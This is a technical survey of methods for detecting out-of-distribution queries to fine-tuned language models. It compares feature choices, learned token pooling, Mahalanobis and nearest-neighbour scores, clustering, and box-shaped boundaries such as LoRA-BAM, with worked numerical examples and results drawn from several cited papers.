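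That position makes an unseen headline topic easier to detect than it was before fine-tuning, when it sat in the middle of the ID data. The Wikipedia sentences become harder to detect, because they previously lay entirely outside the ID data.

The "near perfect" detection in the paper's title depends partly on the choice of ID data. Chen and colleagues tested pretrained features and found an average FPR95 of 0.01% with 20 Newsgroups as ID, but 35.79% with short film reviews as ID and nearly the same OOD datasets. Newsgroup posts average 289 tokens, the short film reviews 19, and the shared OOD datasets between 10 and 48, so length probably made the newsgroup task easier. But length can't be the whole explanation, because IMDB reviews are almost as long as newsgroup posts and the pretrained features still separated the two with an FPR95 of 1.2%.

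A monitor for a medical model will receive both kinds of query. If users ask about tenancy law in the same short, plain sentences they use for medical questions, source and style do little to distinguish the legal questions from the medical ones, so the features must encode the topic.

### Stopping early and combining scores

The number of training epochs gives some control over the trade-off. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on full-length film reviews and used short ones as OOD. Training for ten epochs instead of one barely changed the classifier's accuracy, from 93.8% to 93.9%, but raised the detector's FPR95 from 25.4% to 61.8%. The choice was less clear on 20 Newsgroups, where the same extra training raised accuracy from 79.1% to 85.8% and FPR95 on RTE from 22.1% to 28.5%. Stopping early suits an operator who worries about texts from new sources, but fine-tuning improved detection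 on the headlines, where the OOD topics came from the same source.

A developer could also freeze the pretrained model and train only a classification layer on top, which preserves the pretrained features exactly. In the same paper, this approach reached only 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues propose using both sets of features. Their score, GNOME (from "general textual OOD measurement score"), computes one Mahalanobis distance from the pretrained features and another from the fine-tuned ones. The two distances can be on very different scales, so it standardises each before averaging them:

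GNOME(x) = ½ × [(D_pre(x) − m_pre) / s_pre + (D_ft(x) − m_ft) / s_ft]

D_pre and D_ft are the two distances for query x, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each distance over held-out ID queries. The paper negates the score, so that high scores mean ID. Suppose a query's pretrained distance is four standard deviations above the mean and its fine-tuned distance is at the mean, as might happen with a change of style. Its score without the minus sign is 2, which few ID queries would reach if the distances were roughly normal.

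GNOME had an average FPR95 of 36.88% under non-semantic shift and 36.10% under semantic shift. In each case, this was slightly worse than the better of the two feature sets it combines, pretrained and fine-tuned. But its overall average of 36.50% was much better than the 50.29% for pretrained features alone and 57.42% for fine-tuned features alone. The best competing method, a detector on a model trained with an extra loss to spread its classes apart, averaged 44.63%. When ID and OOD data came from different tasks, which combines both kinds of shift, GNOME averaged 13.02%, compared with 17.90% for pretrained features and 32.29% for fine-tuned ones.

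Averaging the two standardised distances halves the weight of a strong signal that appears in only one set of features. With full-length film reviews as ID, the pretrained features alone had an FPR95 of 1.54%, compared with 8.24% for GNOME. Taking the larger distance instead did slightly worse on average. Joining the two feature vectors before computing a distance was worse still, adding more than 20 points to FPR95 under semantic shift. Skipping standardisation helped a little under semantic shift but made results about seven points worse elsewhere.

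GNOME runs each query a second time, through the pretrained model, so some of its advantage could come from the extra computation. Chen and colleagues checked this by combining the scores of separately fine-tuned models. Two models averaged 56.09%, hardly better than one model alone, and five averaged 55.35%. So the benefit comes from combining two different kinds of features, pretrained and fine-tuned. For a LoRA model, the second run doesn't require a second set of weights, because the system can switch the adapter off.

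### Which layers to read

A model computes a new vector for each token at every layer, and a monitor can read the vectors from any layer. In a classifier, the features closest to the output tend to be the most specialised. Uppaal and colleagues compared features from just before and just after the extra layer that RoBERTa adds for classification. With ordinary fine-tuning on 20 Newsgroups and RTE as the OOD dataset, reading the features after that layer instead of before it raised FPR95 from 28.5% to 37.3%. FPR95 also rose for every other OOD dataset from a different source, with all three of their fine-tuning methods. The difference was small for the headlines, where the in-distribution and OOD data came from the same source.

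Early layers can help as well. Chen and colleagues averaged the token vectors from the pretrained model's last layer, then tried averaging those from the first and last layers together. Adding the first layer cut FPR95 from 56.41% to 47.54% under semantic shift but made no difference under non-semantic shift.

Salimbeni and colleagues made a larger change of this kind in a generative model, their medical version of Llama 2. They compared the output of the last layer (4,096 numbers) with the concatenated small LoRA vectors Ax from all 32 layers (about 1,000 numbers), averaging both over the tokens of the question. The OOD questions came from subjects in MMLU. The table gives AUROC for two scores. The second, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a query's distance to a "background" dataset, here questions about medical research papers.

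| Features | Score | Clinical knowledge | Anatomy | College biology | Computer science | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | Mahalanobis | 0.428 | 0.312 | 0.774 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| LoRA | Mahalanobis | 0.814 | 0.733 | 0.890 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Last layer | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.688 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| LoRA | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.762 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

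Computer science and law questions were easy to detect as OOD with every combination, but anatomy questions were not. With the last layer and the plain Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for anatomy was 0.312, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. This means that a randomly chosen anatomy question gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen held-out question from the medical exam only 31% of the time. By this measure, the anatomy questions typically lie closer to the fine-tuning data than new questions from the same exam do.

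An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score contains information but ranks queries in the wrong order. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.688 on anatomy but 0.001 on law, so the monitor would accept questions about contracts and flag ordinary medical ones. A developer who doesn't know what OOD queries to expect can't tell when to reverse it.

The value may be low because the exam questions are so varied, covering 21 medical subjects and some 2,400 topics. Many of them would then lie far from the centre of the data, while plain anatomy questions could fall in its most crowded region. The nearest-neighbour score, which uses no centre, also had an AUROC of only 0.296 on anatomy, so a badly placed centre is unlikely to be the only problem.

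The LoRA features raised the figure for anatomy to 0.733. Salimbeni and colleagues credit the LoRA modules, which is plausible. Training adjusts the matrix A to pick out whatever in a layer's input is useful for the new task, so Ax should be sensitive to how medical a question is. But the LoRA features also came from 32 layers, while the ordinary features came from only one. The paper joined layers only for LoRA because its vectors are so short. Joining the ordinary outputs of all 32 layers would have produced 131,072 numbers. The comparison therefore can't show whether the monitor gained from using LoRA or from reading all the layers. Testing Ax from the last layer alone would help to separate the two, as would compressing the ordinary outputs of every layer to the same length as the joined LoRA vector.

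The gain also depends on the score. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, last-layer features already reached 0.730 on anatomy, and LoRA added only 0.032. LoRA features are mostly a convenience there, because they let a developer do nearly as well on anatomy without a background dataset. On college biology, the background dataset mattered more than the choice of features.

### What averaging over tokens loses

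A query of 50 tokens yields 50 vectors at each layer, but most monitors need only one. In encoders such as RoBERTa, a monitor can use the vector for the opening marker, which can include information from the whole text. In a generative model such as Llama 2, each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so the first vector contains no information about the rest of the query. The usual alternative is to average the vectors for all the tokens.

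Evidence from encoders is mixed on whether to read features from the opening marker or average them over tokens. When Chen and colleagues switched the pretrained features from the opening marker to the average, FPR95 fell from 70.68% to 56.41% under semantic shift but rose from 29.90% to 36.14% under non-semantic shift. Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference, but they tested on 20 Newsgroups, where the pretrained features were already close to perfect, so neither option could do much better than the other.

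Averaging features over all tokens can hide a short part of a query. If a user describes a medical history in 190 tokens and then asks in ten more whether a landlord can evict them for being ill, the tokens about eviction make up only 5% of the average, so the query's vector will look overwhelmingly medical.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example, in which averaging the token vectors removes the entire difference between ID and OOD texts. Each text has two tokens, each represented by a vector of two numbers. ID texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No token in an OOD text resembles any token in an ID text, but every text averages to roughly (0, 0), so a detector that works with averages can't distinguish them.

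### Learned pooling

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights from ID data. (The name stands for attention pooling, after the mechanism that language models use to weight tokens.) It starts from a vector w, called a query vector in this literature, though it has nothing to do with the user's query. For a text with token vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, the weight of token s is

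a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w·z_t)

where the sum runs over all tokens t in the text. The weights add up to 1, and tokens that point in the direction of w get more of the total. The setting β controls how uneven the weights are. At β = 0 every token gets the same weight, which brings back the plain average.

The method computes the weighted average z̄ of the text's tokens and, in the same way, a weighted average μ over all the tokens in the ID data. The text's OOD score is the squared difference between the two along w:

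d² = (w·z̄ − w·μ)²

In the two-token example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The tokens of an ID text have w·z of about 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and w·z̄ is 1.93. The value for the whole ID dataset is about the same, so the squared difference between the two is close to zero. Both tokens of an OOD text have w·z of about 0, so w·z̄ is also about 0 and the squared difference is about 3.7, which means the weighted average separates ID from OOD texts that the plain average could not.

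A real detector needs many such directions, so Hofmann and colleagues add up d² over hundreds of them, each with its own w or small group of w's. They choose the vectors by gradient descent to minimise the average d² on ID texts. Shrinking every w to zero would achieve that trivially, so the training objective also penalises short vectors. The language model stays frozen. If β is zero, the texts are equally long, and there are as many directions as entries in the feature vector, the sum equals the Mahalanobis distance of the plain average. AP-OOD therefore extends the detector from the earlier experiments.

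The paper's main test used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. It measured how well each detector recognised out-of-distribution text: articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, articles from a collection of 38 news publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. Even small shifts can matter a good deal. The paper cites an earlier finding that a model trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

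The Mahalanobis distance on plain averages detected Reddit posts and dialogues easily, with an FPR95 below 3%, but its FPR95 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles was 92.16%. On those articles, AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 12.88%, and its best rival, which trains a small network to map ID vectors close to a single point, had 74.20%. Averaged over the four datasets, the FPR95 was 39.69% for the Mahalanobis distance, 27.84% for the rival and 4.67% for AP-OOD.

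Hofmann and colleagues varied β to check that the pooling was responsible. The average FPR95 fell from 58.64% at β = 0 to 3.96% at β = 0.25. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the β = 0 version was worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis detector. Larger values of β were less effective, with an average of 18.16% at β = 2.

The choice of β is a weak point. The paper calls this test unsupervised because AP-OOD trained only on ID texts, but the researchers picked β and the number of query vectors by measuring how well each version recognised general web text as OOD. A developer would have to do the same or guess both values. The weights also give little insight into why AP-OOD flags a text. When the researchers examined some of the OOD outputs, they had trouble tracing a high score to particular tokens.

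Translation was much harder. For a model trained to translate English into French, AP-OOD reduced the average FPR95 over eight OOD datasets from 80.49%, the result of simply averaging the token vectors, to 75.25%. This was the best overall result, but it still meant accepting about three in four OOD texts. Better pooling can keep information that averaging loses, but only if the token vectors contain it.

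All these results use vectors that the model computes as it reads the input. A monitor can also wait for the model to write its answer and use the vectors from the answer. With AP-OOD, detection was then worse for summaries, where the average FPR95 rose from 4.67% to 16.26%, and somewhat better for translations, where it fell from 75.25% to 70.37%. Monitoring the input takes far less time when the system ends up refusing. On a batch of 32 texts, PEGASUS took 28 milliseconds to read the input and about 35 seconds to generate the output. AP-OOD added 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 for the Mahalanobis distance.

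### Evidence from larger generative models

Most of these findings come from models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on one model with the same general design as today's chatbots, the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia. AP-OOD's average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.68 for the Mahalanobis distance on plain averages, but its average FPR95 was still 55.81%. The ID data in that test was Pythia's pretraining corpus, so the result isn't evidence about fine-tuned models. The paper leaves larger models to future work and lists some obstacles. Their training data is often secret, and so broad that texts clearly outside it are hard to find. They also go through several phases of training, which makes it unclear what should count as ID. A developer who defines ID by a known fine-tuning dataset avoids much of this difficulty.

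In the largest of the four studies, Salimbeni and colleagues compared two kinds of features within a fine-tuned Llama 2, but didn't test how well the original model separates anatomy questions from medical exam questions. They also tested only changes of subject, so their results don't show whether LoRA features miss a change of style.

Fine-tuning probably does less damage in such models. A classifier learns to sort texts into a few classes and can discard information that doesn't help with that, whereas a model that writes answers still needs information about length, tone and word order. Liu and colleagues' finding that generative fine-tuning harms detection less as training goes on is consistent with this. LoRA also changes the model less than full fine-tuning does. However, larger models don't always have better features. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained features of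 the larger RoBERTa had an FPR95 of 58.72% under non-semantic shift, about twice that of the smaller one.

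## Boundaries from distances and clusters

After choosing the features, the developer needs a rule for turning a query's feature vector into an OOD score. The rule can compare the vector with one centre for all the fine-tuning data, with individual stored examples, or with the centres of several clusters.

Six made-up training queries, with two features each, are enough to show how these rules fail. They form two groups:

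- (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1)
- (9, 0), (10, 2), (11, 1)

The mean of all six is (5.5, 1). A good monitor should flag a new query with that feature vector, because it lies in the gap between the groups, 3.5 units from the nearest training query, while every training query is within 2.24 units of its own nearest neighbour.

### Cosine similarity to the mean

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. If z is the query's feature vector and μ is the mean of the fine-tuning vectors, the OOD score is

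s(z) = 1 − (z·μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The score is 0 when z points in the same direction as μ and 2 when it points the opposite way. The developer has to store only μ.

The query in the gap scores 0, so the monitor treats it as perfectly familiar. A query at (55, 10), far beyond all the data, also scores 0, because the angle doesn't depend on length. The training query (1, 2) scores 0.4 because it points in a different direction from the mean. The point (0, 0) has no direction, so it has no score. Real feature vectors are almost never all zeros, but the other problems can occur in any number of dimensions.

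### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z is from μ, relative to how much the data vary in that direction:

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ has one row and one column per feature and contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. In the example, the first feature has a variance of 20.9 and the second only 0.67, so a one-unit step from the mean adds much more distance along the second. Points at equal distance from the mean form an ellipse. The method amounts to fitting a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the data and flagging queries that are improbable under it.

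The query in the gap is at the mean, so its distance is zero. The six training queries have squared distances between 0.59 and 2.70, so any threshold low enough to flag the new query would also flag all six. An ellipse that contains two points also contains everything on the straight line between them, so no single ellipse can include both groups and leave out the gap.

*Rainproof* (2022) describes the same problem in real text generators. It plots their features, finds several separate groups, and calls the assumption of a single group flawed for text generation. Classifiers avoid much of the problem because their training data have class labels. The monitor can then measure the distance to the nearest class mean:

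D²(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ describes the variation within classes, and all classes share it. If the two groups in the example are classes, their means are (1, 1) and (10, 1). Every training query then has a squared distance of 2, and the query in the gap has a squared distance of 40.5.

Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. With 1,024 features, the matrix has no inverse unless there are more than 1,024 training queries. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) uses a pseudo-inverse, which exists for any amount of data but ignores directions in which the ID data do not vary. An OOD query that differs from the mean only in one of those directions would have a distance of zero.

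### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Even with enough data, the Mahalanobis distance often misses near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, investigated why by splitting the distance into a sum over independent directions:

D²(z) = Σ_j l_j² / λ_j

where l_j is how far z lies from the mean along direction j, λ_j is the variance of the data in that direction, and the sum runs over all directions. They tested an image classifier on OOD pictures from a similar dataset. The OOD pictures stood out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, ID and OOD pictures had about the same distance, but there were so many of these directions that they made up much of the total and obscured the difference.

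The fix is to subtract a second distance, measured from a "background" distribution:

RMD(z) = D²(z) − D₀²(z)

For a classifier, the background is a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without class labels. Directions that don't distinguish the classes contribute about equally to both terms, so they cancel out. On the images, this raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

The relative distance's advantage can disappear after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues also tested BERT on requests to an assistant, treating unknown requests as OOD. With the pretrained model, using the relative distance instead of the plain distance raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. With the fine-tuned model, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features. But on genomic sequences, the plain distance peaked at 0.775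 early in fine-tuning and fell to 0.559 by the end, when the relative distance reached 0.720.

The covariance estimate is another possible weak point. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirms that the plain distance has difficulty detecting near-OOD images. Adjusting the covariance raised the plain distance's average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80 and improved detection with the relative distance.

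A model that generates text has no classes, so the background has to come from another dataset. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fitted one Gaussian to the BBC articles used to fine-tune a summarisation model and another to general web text. A negative score means a text is closer to the BBC articles than to the web text. When computed on vectors from the input text, the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and from 0.799 to 0.930 on articles from 38 other publishers.

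The relative distance did worse than the plain one on legal texts given to an English–French translation model, with an AUROC of 0.389 compared with 0.511. The legal texts shared more of their words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why no method detected them as OOD. The features may mostly reflect a text's words, which can be familiar even when its content is not.

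The two papers that use a separate background dataset differ on how much the choice of dataset matters. Ren and colleagues replaced the background for their translation model with a different set of web sentences and got very similar results. Salimbeni and colleagues, whose background was questions about medical research papers, warn that near-OOD detection depends heavily on choosing a good background. Both could be right, since two broad samples of the web probably resemble each other far more than either resembles medical research. Also, if a narrow background varies less than the fine-tuning data in some direction, a query far out in that direction gets a negative score and passes the monitor.

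With last-layer features, Salimbeni and colleagues report relative-distance scores of 0.998, 0.997 and 0.999 for college biology, computer science and law. The 2022 paper on text generators reports the same three numbers, in the same order, for unrelated sets of Reddit posts and dialogues. Scores this close to 1 can coincide by chance, but the biology result needs replication because the plain distance reached only 0.774 on the same subject.

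A separate background dataset does not solve the problem of the gap. If the background has the same mean as the fine-tuning data and varies more in every direction, the query at (5.5, 1) still gets the lowest score.

### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour score uses no centre. It is the distance from the query to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored fine-tuning vectors:

s_k(z) = ‖ẑ − ẑ₍ₖ₎‖

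where ẑ is z divided by its own length and ẑ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored vector, scaled in the same way. If we leave out the scaling and set k to 1, the query in the gap scores 3.5 and no training query scores above 2.24, so a threshold of 3 separates them.

However, k has to be smaller than the smallest group that the monitor should recognise. Each training query here has only two neighbours in its own group, so if k is 3, its third neighbour is in the other group, at least 7.07 units away. The query in the gap is only 4.61 units from its third neighbour, so it again seems more typical than all of the training data.

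A very small k is also risky, because one stray example can make the monitor accept inputs it should flag. If a question about tenancy law has slipped into a medical dataset, a monitor with k set to 1 will accept similar legal questions. With k set to 5, it would need five such examples to accept them. Researchers use very different values of k. Salimbeni and colleagues, for example, set it to 100.

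Uppaal and colleagues compared nearest neighbours with the Mahalanobis distance to class means, using features from a pretrained RoBERTa. On news headlines about unseen topics, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.816 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.550. But when full-length film reviews were ID and short ones OOD, nearest neighbours wrongly accepted 21.0% of the short reviews at the usual threshold, compared with 0.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. Both results are consistent with how the scores work. Headlines on old and new topics overlap in feature space, so the distance to a class mean barely separates them, but a headline on a new topic may still have few close neighbours. A change in length moves the short reviews away from the ID data, perhaps in a direction where those data hardly vary, and the Mahalanobis distance gives such directions extra weight.

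### Why studies disagree about cosine

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu and colleagues concluded that cosine distance outperformed other detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. But when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model in the ordinary way, cosine similarity flagged far fewer near-OOD questions than Mahalanobis distance did.

The two groups were not testing the same score. Wu and colleagues compared each query with the mean. Liu and colleagues used a score from Zhou and colleagues, which compares the query with the most similar example in a held-out set of ID texts:

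s(z) = −max over i of cos(z, z_i)

For vectors of length 1, this score ranks queries exactly as the nearest-neighbour score does with k = 1, because the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Unlike a single mean direction, it can therefore handle several groups.

The advantage Liu and colleagues found for cosine also depended on how much data the detector had. The table shows AUROC for LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on half of the request types in one domain and tested on the other half.

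| ID data | Score | 1 example per class | 5 per class | 10 per class | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests | Mahalanobis | 0.500 | 0.863 | 0.937 | 0.958 |
| Banking requests | Cosine | 0.905 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Travel requests | Mahalanobis | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Travel requests | Cosine | 0.910 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.978 |

With one example per class, every example is its own class mean, so the variation within classes is zero and the Mahalanobis distance does no better than chance. With all the data, the Mahalanobis and cosine scores perform almost equally well, although cosine has a lower FPR95 on the banking requests (14.7% against 23.1%).

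Liu and colleagues attribute cosine's success to how widely large models spread their vectors. They found that the average cosine similarity between pairs of assistant requests was 0.9991 in RoBERTa (an angle of about 2 degrees) and 0.47 in LLaMA-7B (about 62 degrees). When all vectors point in almost the same direction, the angles between them do little to distinguish texts.

The measurements don't fully explain the results, because a detector can work with small angles as long as they come in the right order. In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, cosine and the Mahalanobis distance both had an AUROC of 0.998 with a pretrained RoBERTa and newsgroup posts as ID. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned RoBERTa, cosine averaged 0.982 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.985. LLaMA's vectors are also still far from evenly spread, since an even spread would give an average similarity near zero.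 Changing the model mattered more than changing the score. With all the banking data, fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 0.821 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.793 with cosine, compared with 0.958 and 0.964 for LLaMA-7B.

The two conflicting studies also used different features and data. Liu and colleagues used the model's vector for the last token of short texts with class labels. Wu and colleagues used the low-rank LoRA vector Ax for medical exam questions. Those questions cover so many topics that their mean direction may represent none of them well. Running both cosine scores on the same LoRA features would show how much of the disagreement comes from using the mean.

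### One region per cluster

Clustering is a compromise between a single centre and storing every example. Question-answering datasets rarely have suitable class labels, so the developer can let an algorithm find the groups. The usual choice is k-means. It starts with m provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. (The k in its name is the number of clusters, here called m to avoid confusion with the k of nearest neighbours.) The OOD score is the distance to the nearest centre c_i:

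s(z) = min over i of ‖z − c_i‖

With m = 2, k-means finds the centres (1, 1) and (10, 1) in the example. Every training query is within 1.42 units of its centre, while the query in the gap is 4.5 units from both. With a distance threshold of 2, the boundary is a circle around each group, and the query in the gap falls outside both circles.

A developer can give each cluster a circle with its own radius, or its own ellipse, though fitting an ellipse in 1,024 dimensions requires more than 1,024 examples in every cluster. Wu and colleagues draw a box around each cluster. They argue that earlier distance-based monitors for language models are limited because their boundaries have to be convex, as a single ellipse is. This applies to monitors with one centre, but nearest neighbours and k-means with simple circles can also exclude a gap between groups of examples.

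### Choosing the number of clusters

If there are too few clusters, the boundary again includes the gaps between groups of training queries. In the example, a single cluster would have its centre at (5.5, 1), exactly where the unfamiliar query is. Too many clusters make the monitor overfit the training data. Six clusters would put a centre on every training query, which makes the score the same as nearest neighbours with k = 1. If the developer also fits each region to the spread of its own cluster, the six regions shrink to points, and the monitor flags an ordinary new query at (1, 1), in the middle of the first group.

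In *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) chose the number of clusters by trying 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 and keeping the one with the best AUROC on a validation set. Computing AUROC requires OOD examples, and theirs came from the same source as those in the final test.

The best number of clusters was often much larger than the number of topics. When half of the 77 request types in a banking dataset were ID, tuning led to 4,000 clusters for roughly 4,500 training queries. With almost one cluster per query, k-means should perform much like nearest neighbours, and both had an AUROC of 0.923.

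When there are no OOD examples, held-out ID queries can help in choosing the number of clusters. If they lie much further from the centres than the training queries do, there are too many clusters, and they fit the training data too closely. This check cannot detect too few clusters, because ID queries never fall in the gaps. Wu and colleagues do not report how many clusters they used.

### Storage, speed and soft clustering

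The table shows how many numbers each method has to store for a monitor with 1,024 features and 10,000 fine-tuning queries.

| Method | What the developer stores | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the mean | One mean | 1,024 |
| k-means with 100 clusters | 100 centres | 102,400 |
| Mahalanobis, one centre | One mean and one inverse covariance matrix | 1.05 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Two means and two inverse matrices | 2.10 million |
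| Nearest neighbours | All 10,000 vectors | 10.24 million |

Each method uses every stored number about once per query, so the same column gives the approximate number of multiplications. Only nearest neighbours needs more storage and computation as the fine-tuning set grows. With a fine-tuning set of a million queries, it would have to store about a billion numbers.

Soft clustering aims to match the accuracy of nearest neighbours at lower cost. In k-means, each vector belongs to one centre. Gulati and colleagues instead approximate it as a weighted combination of several nearby centres, with no negative weights. The OOD score is the error that remains under the best weights:

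s(z) = min over weights w_i ≥ 0 of ½ ‖φ(z) − Σ_i w_i φ(c_i)‖²

The function φ represents a chosen measure of similarity between vectors, called a kernel. The paper's formula omits a term that depends only on the query's similarity to itself, which is constant for many kernels. The choice of kernel affects whether the method detects a gap. If φ left vectors unchanged, half of (1, 1) plus half of (10, 1) would reproduce (5.5, 1) exactly, and the query in the gap would have no error. With a kernel whose similarity falls quickly with distance, the query has little similarity to either centre, so its error stays high.

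The abstract's claims of up to 11 times faster inference and 87% less storage are relative to nearest neighbours storing all 15,000 training queries from a dataset of requests to an assistant. Soft clustering kept 2,000 centres and took 0.60 seconds, against 7.01 for nearest neighbours. Plain k-means also used 2,000 centres and took 0.72 seconds, so most of the saving comes from clustering itself rather than from the soft weights. On a larger set of news articles, k-means was slightly faster than the fastest soft version (0.89 seconds against 0.95).

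These times exclude the time taken to run the language model. If they cover the whole test set of 5,500 queries, as they seem to, nearest neighbours took little more than a millisecond per query, which is a small delay for a system that takes seconds to write an answer.

Soft clustering can also remove little-used centres during training. On newsgroup posts with a quarter of the topics as ID, this left fewer than 100 centres, and AUROC stayed about as high as with 2,000. A version that learns separate centres for each class can be much slower. It took about 86 seconds on the assistant requests because it checks 150 classes one after another.

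The gains in accuracy from soft clustering depend on the features. With features from a fine-tuned encoder, soft clustering reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the assistant requests, compared with 0.979 for both k-means and nearest neighbours. On newsgroup posts with half the topics as ID, k-means scored 0.819 and soft clustering 0.810. When Gulati and colleagues used the encoder without fine-tuning it, soft clustering scored 0.725 on the same posts, compared with 0.691 for nearest neighbours and 0.686 for k-means. These results all come from an encoder with 82 million parameters, so the method's accuracy on the features of a large generative model is still an open question.

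## Box-shaped boundaries

A box stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in a cluster of fine-tuning queries. A new query is inside the box if each of its features lies between the two values stored for that feature. A monitor can check this without computing a distance or a covariance matrix. Using a separate box for each cluster leaves out the gaps between clusters.

A union of such boxes is a box abstraction. The term comes from program analysis, where an abstraction replaces a complicated set of values with a simpler set that contains it. According to Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, two research groups developed box monitors for neural networks independently at about the same time. Henzinger and colleagues wanted to detect novel images, while the other group wanted to prove that a network could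 not produce an unsafe output. Such networks can be too large to verify as a whole, so the proof covered only the later layers, and only for feature values inside the box. The monitor checked during use that the values were inside it.

### Building and checking boxes

Henzinger and colleagues built their monitor for an image classifier. They ran the training images through the network and recorded the activation vectors at a chosen layer, keeping only images that the network classified correctly. They divided the vectors for each class into clusters with k-means, adding clusters until the fit stopped improving by more than a set proportion. For each cluster, they stored the minimum and maximum of every feature.

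The network predicts a class for each new image, and the monitor accepts the prediction if the image's vector lies inside at least one of that class's boxes. If the network classifies an image as a 3 but the image's vector lies only in a box for the digit 8, the monitor issues a warning.

Building a box around m vectors with d features takes time proportional to d × m, because the developer reads each number once. Checking a query against one box takes time proportional to d. A box needs 2d stored numbers however many examples it contains, so 100 boxes with 1,024 features need 204,800 numbers, twice as many as 100 k-means centres need. New training data can only move the bounds outward, so the developer can update a box without keeping the old vectors. On a laptop, monitoring four layers for 10,000 images of handwritten digits took about two seconds.

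### What the boxes guarantee

A monitor built this way never rejects an input used to build it, as long as the network stays the same, because the stored range includes every recorded value. This guarantee doesn't limit the false-alarm rate on new ID queries. Henzinger and colleagues show that false alarms end only when the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. A developer with a finite dataset can't confirm that this has happened.

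A box that contains all the training data can still exclude a lot of new data of the same kind. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained model to turn each of 1,904 ways of asking a chatbot whether it is a robot into 384 numbers, then drew a box around the results. The box contained all the training sentences but only 74% of held-out sentences of the same kind, so a monitor based on it would have raised false alarms on the other 26%.

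A query that falls outside a tight box has at least one feature value beyond the range recorded in that cluster. Falling inside the box is only weak evidence that a query resembles the training data, because the combination of its values may still be unlike any training example even when no single value is extreme. The box can't be used to detect such combinations because it stores only the extremes of each feature. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running a second kind of detector alongside the monitor to catch novel inputs that fall inside the box.

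They tested the method on four image datasets, training a network on some of the classes and treating the rest as novel. When the network was trained on only a few classes, thresholds on the classifier's confidence performed poorly and the boxes did better. In one variant, they also used the test images of known classes to build the boxes. This necessarily eliminated false alarms, because a monitor accepts everything it was built from. Detection of novel images often barely changed, so the boxes could often be larger without accepting many more novel images. The traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to cover the known classes well, so the researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged each box by 10%.

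### Boxes on LoRA features

LoRA-BAM applies boxes to a generative language model. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model using LoRA with a rank of 32, and built the monitor in four steps:

1. Run every fine-tuning query through the model and record its LoRA feature vector, Ax.
2. Divide the vectors into m clusters with k-means.
3. For each cluster i and feature j, find the minimum ℓ_ij, the maximum u_ij and the standard deviation σ_ij.
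4. Move both sides outward by Δ standard deviations, so that the accepted range for feature j becomes [ℓ_ij − Δσ_ij, u_ij + Δσ_ij].

The monitor flags a query if its vector lies outside all m enlarged boxes. A generative model doesn't predict a class that could narrow the search, so the monitor may have to check every box. This takes at most 2md comparisons.

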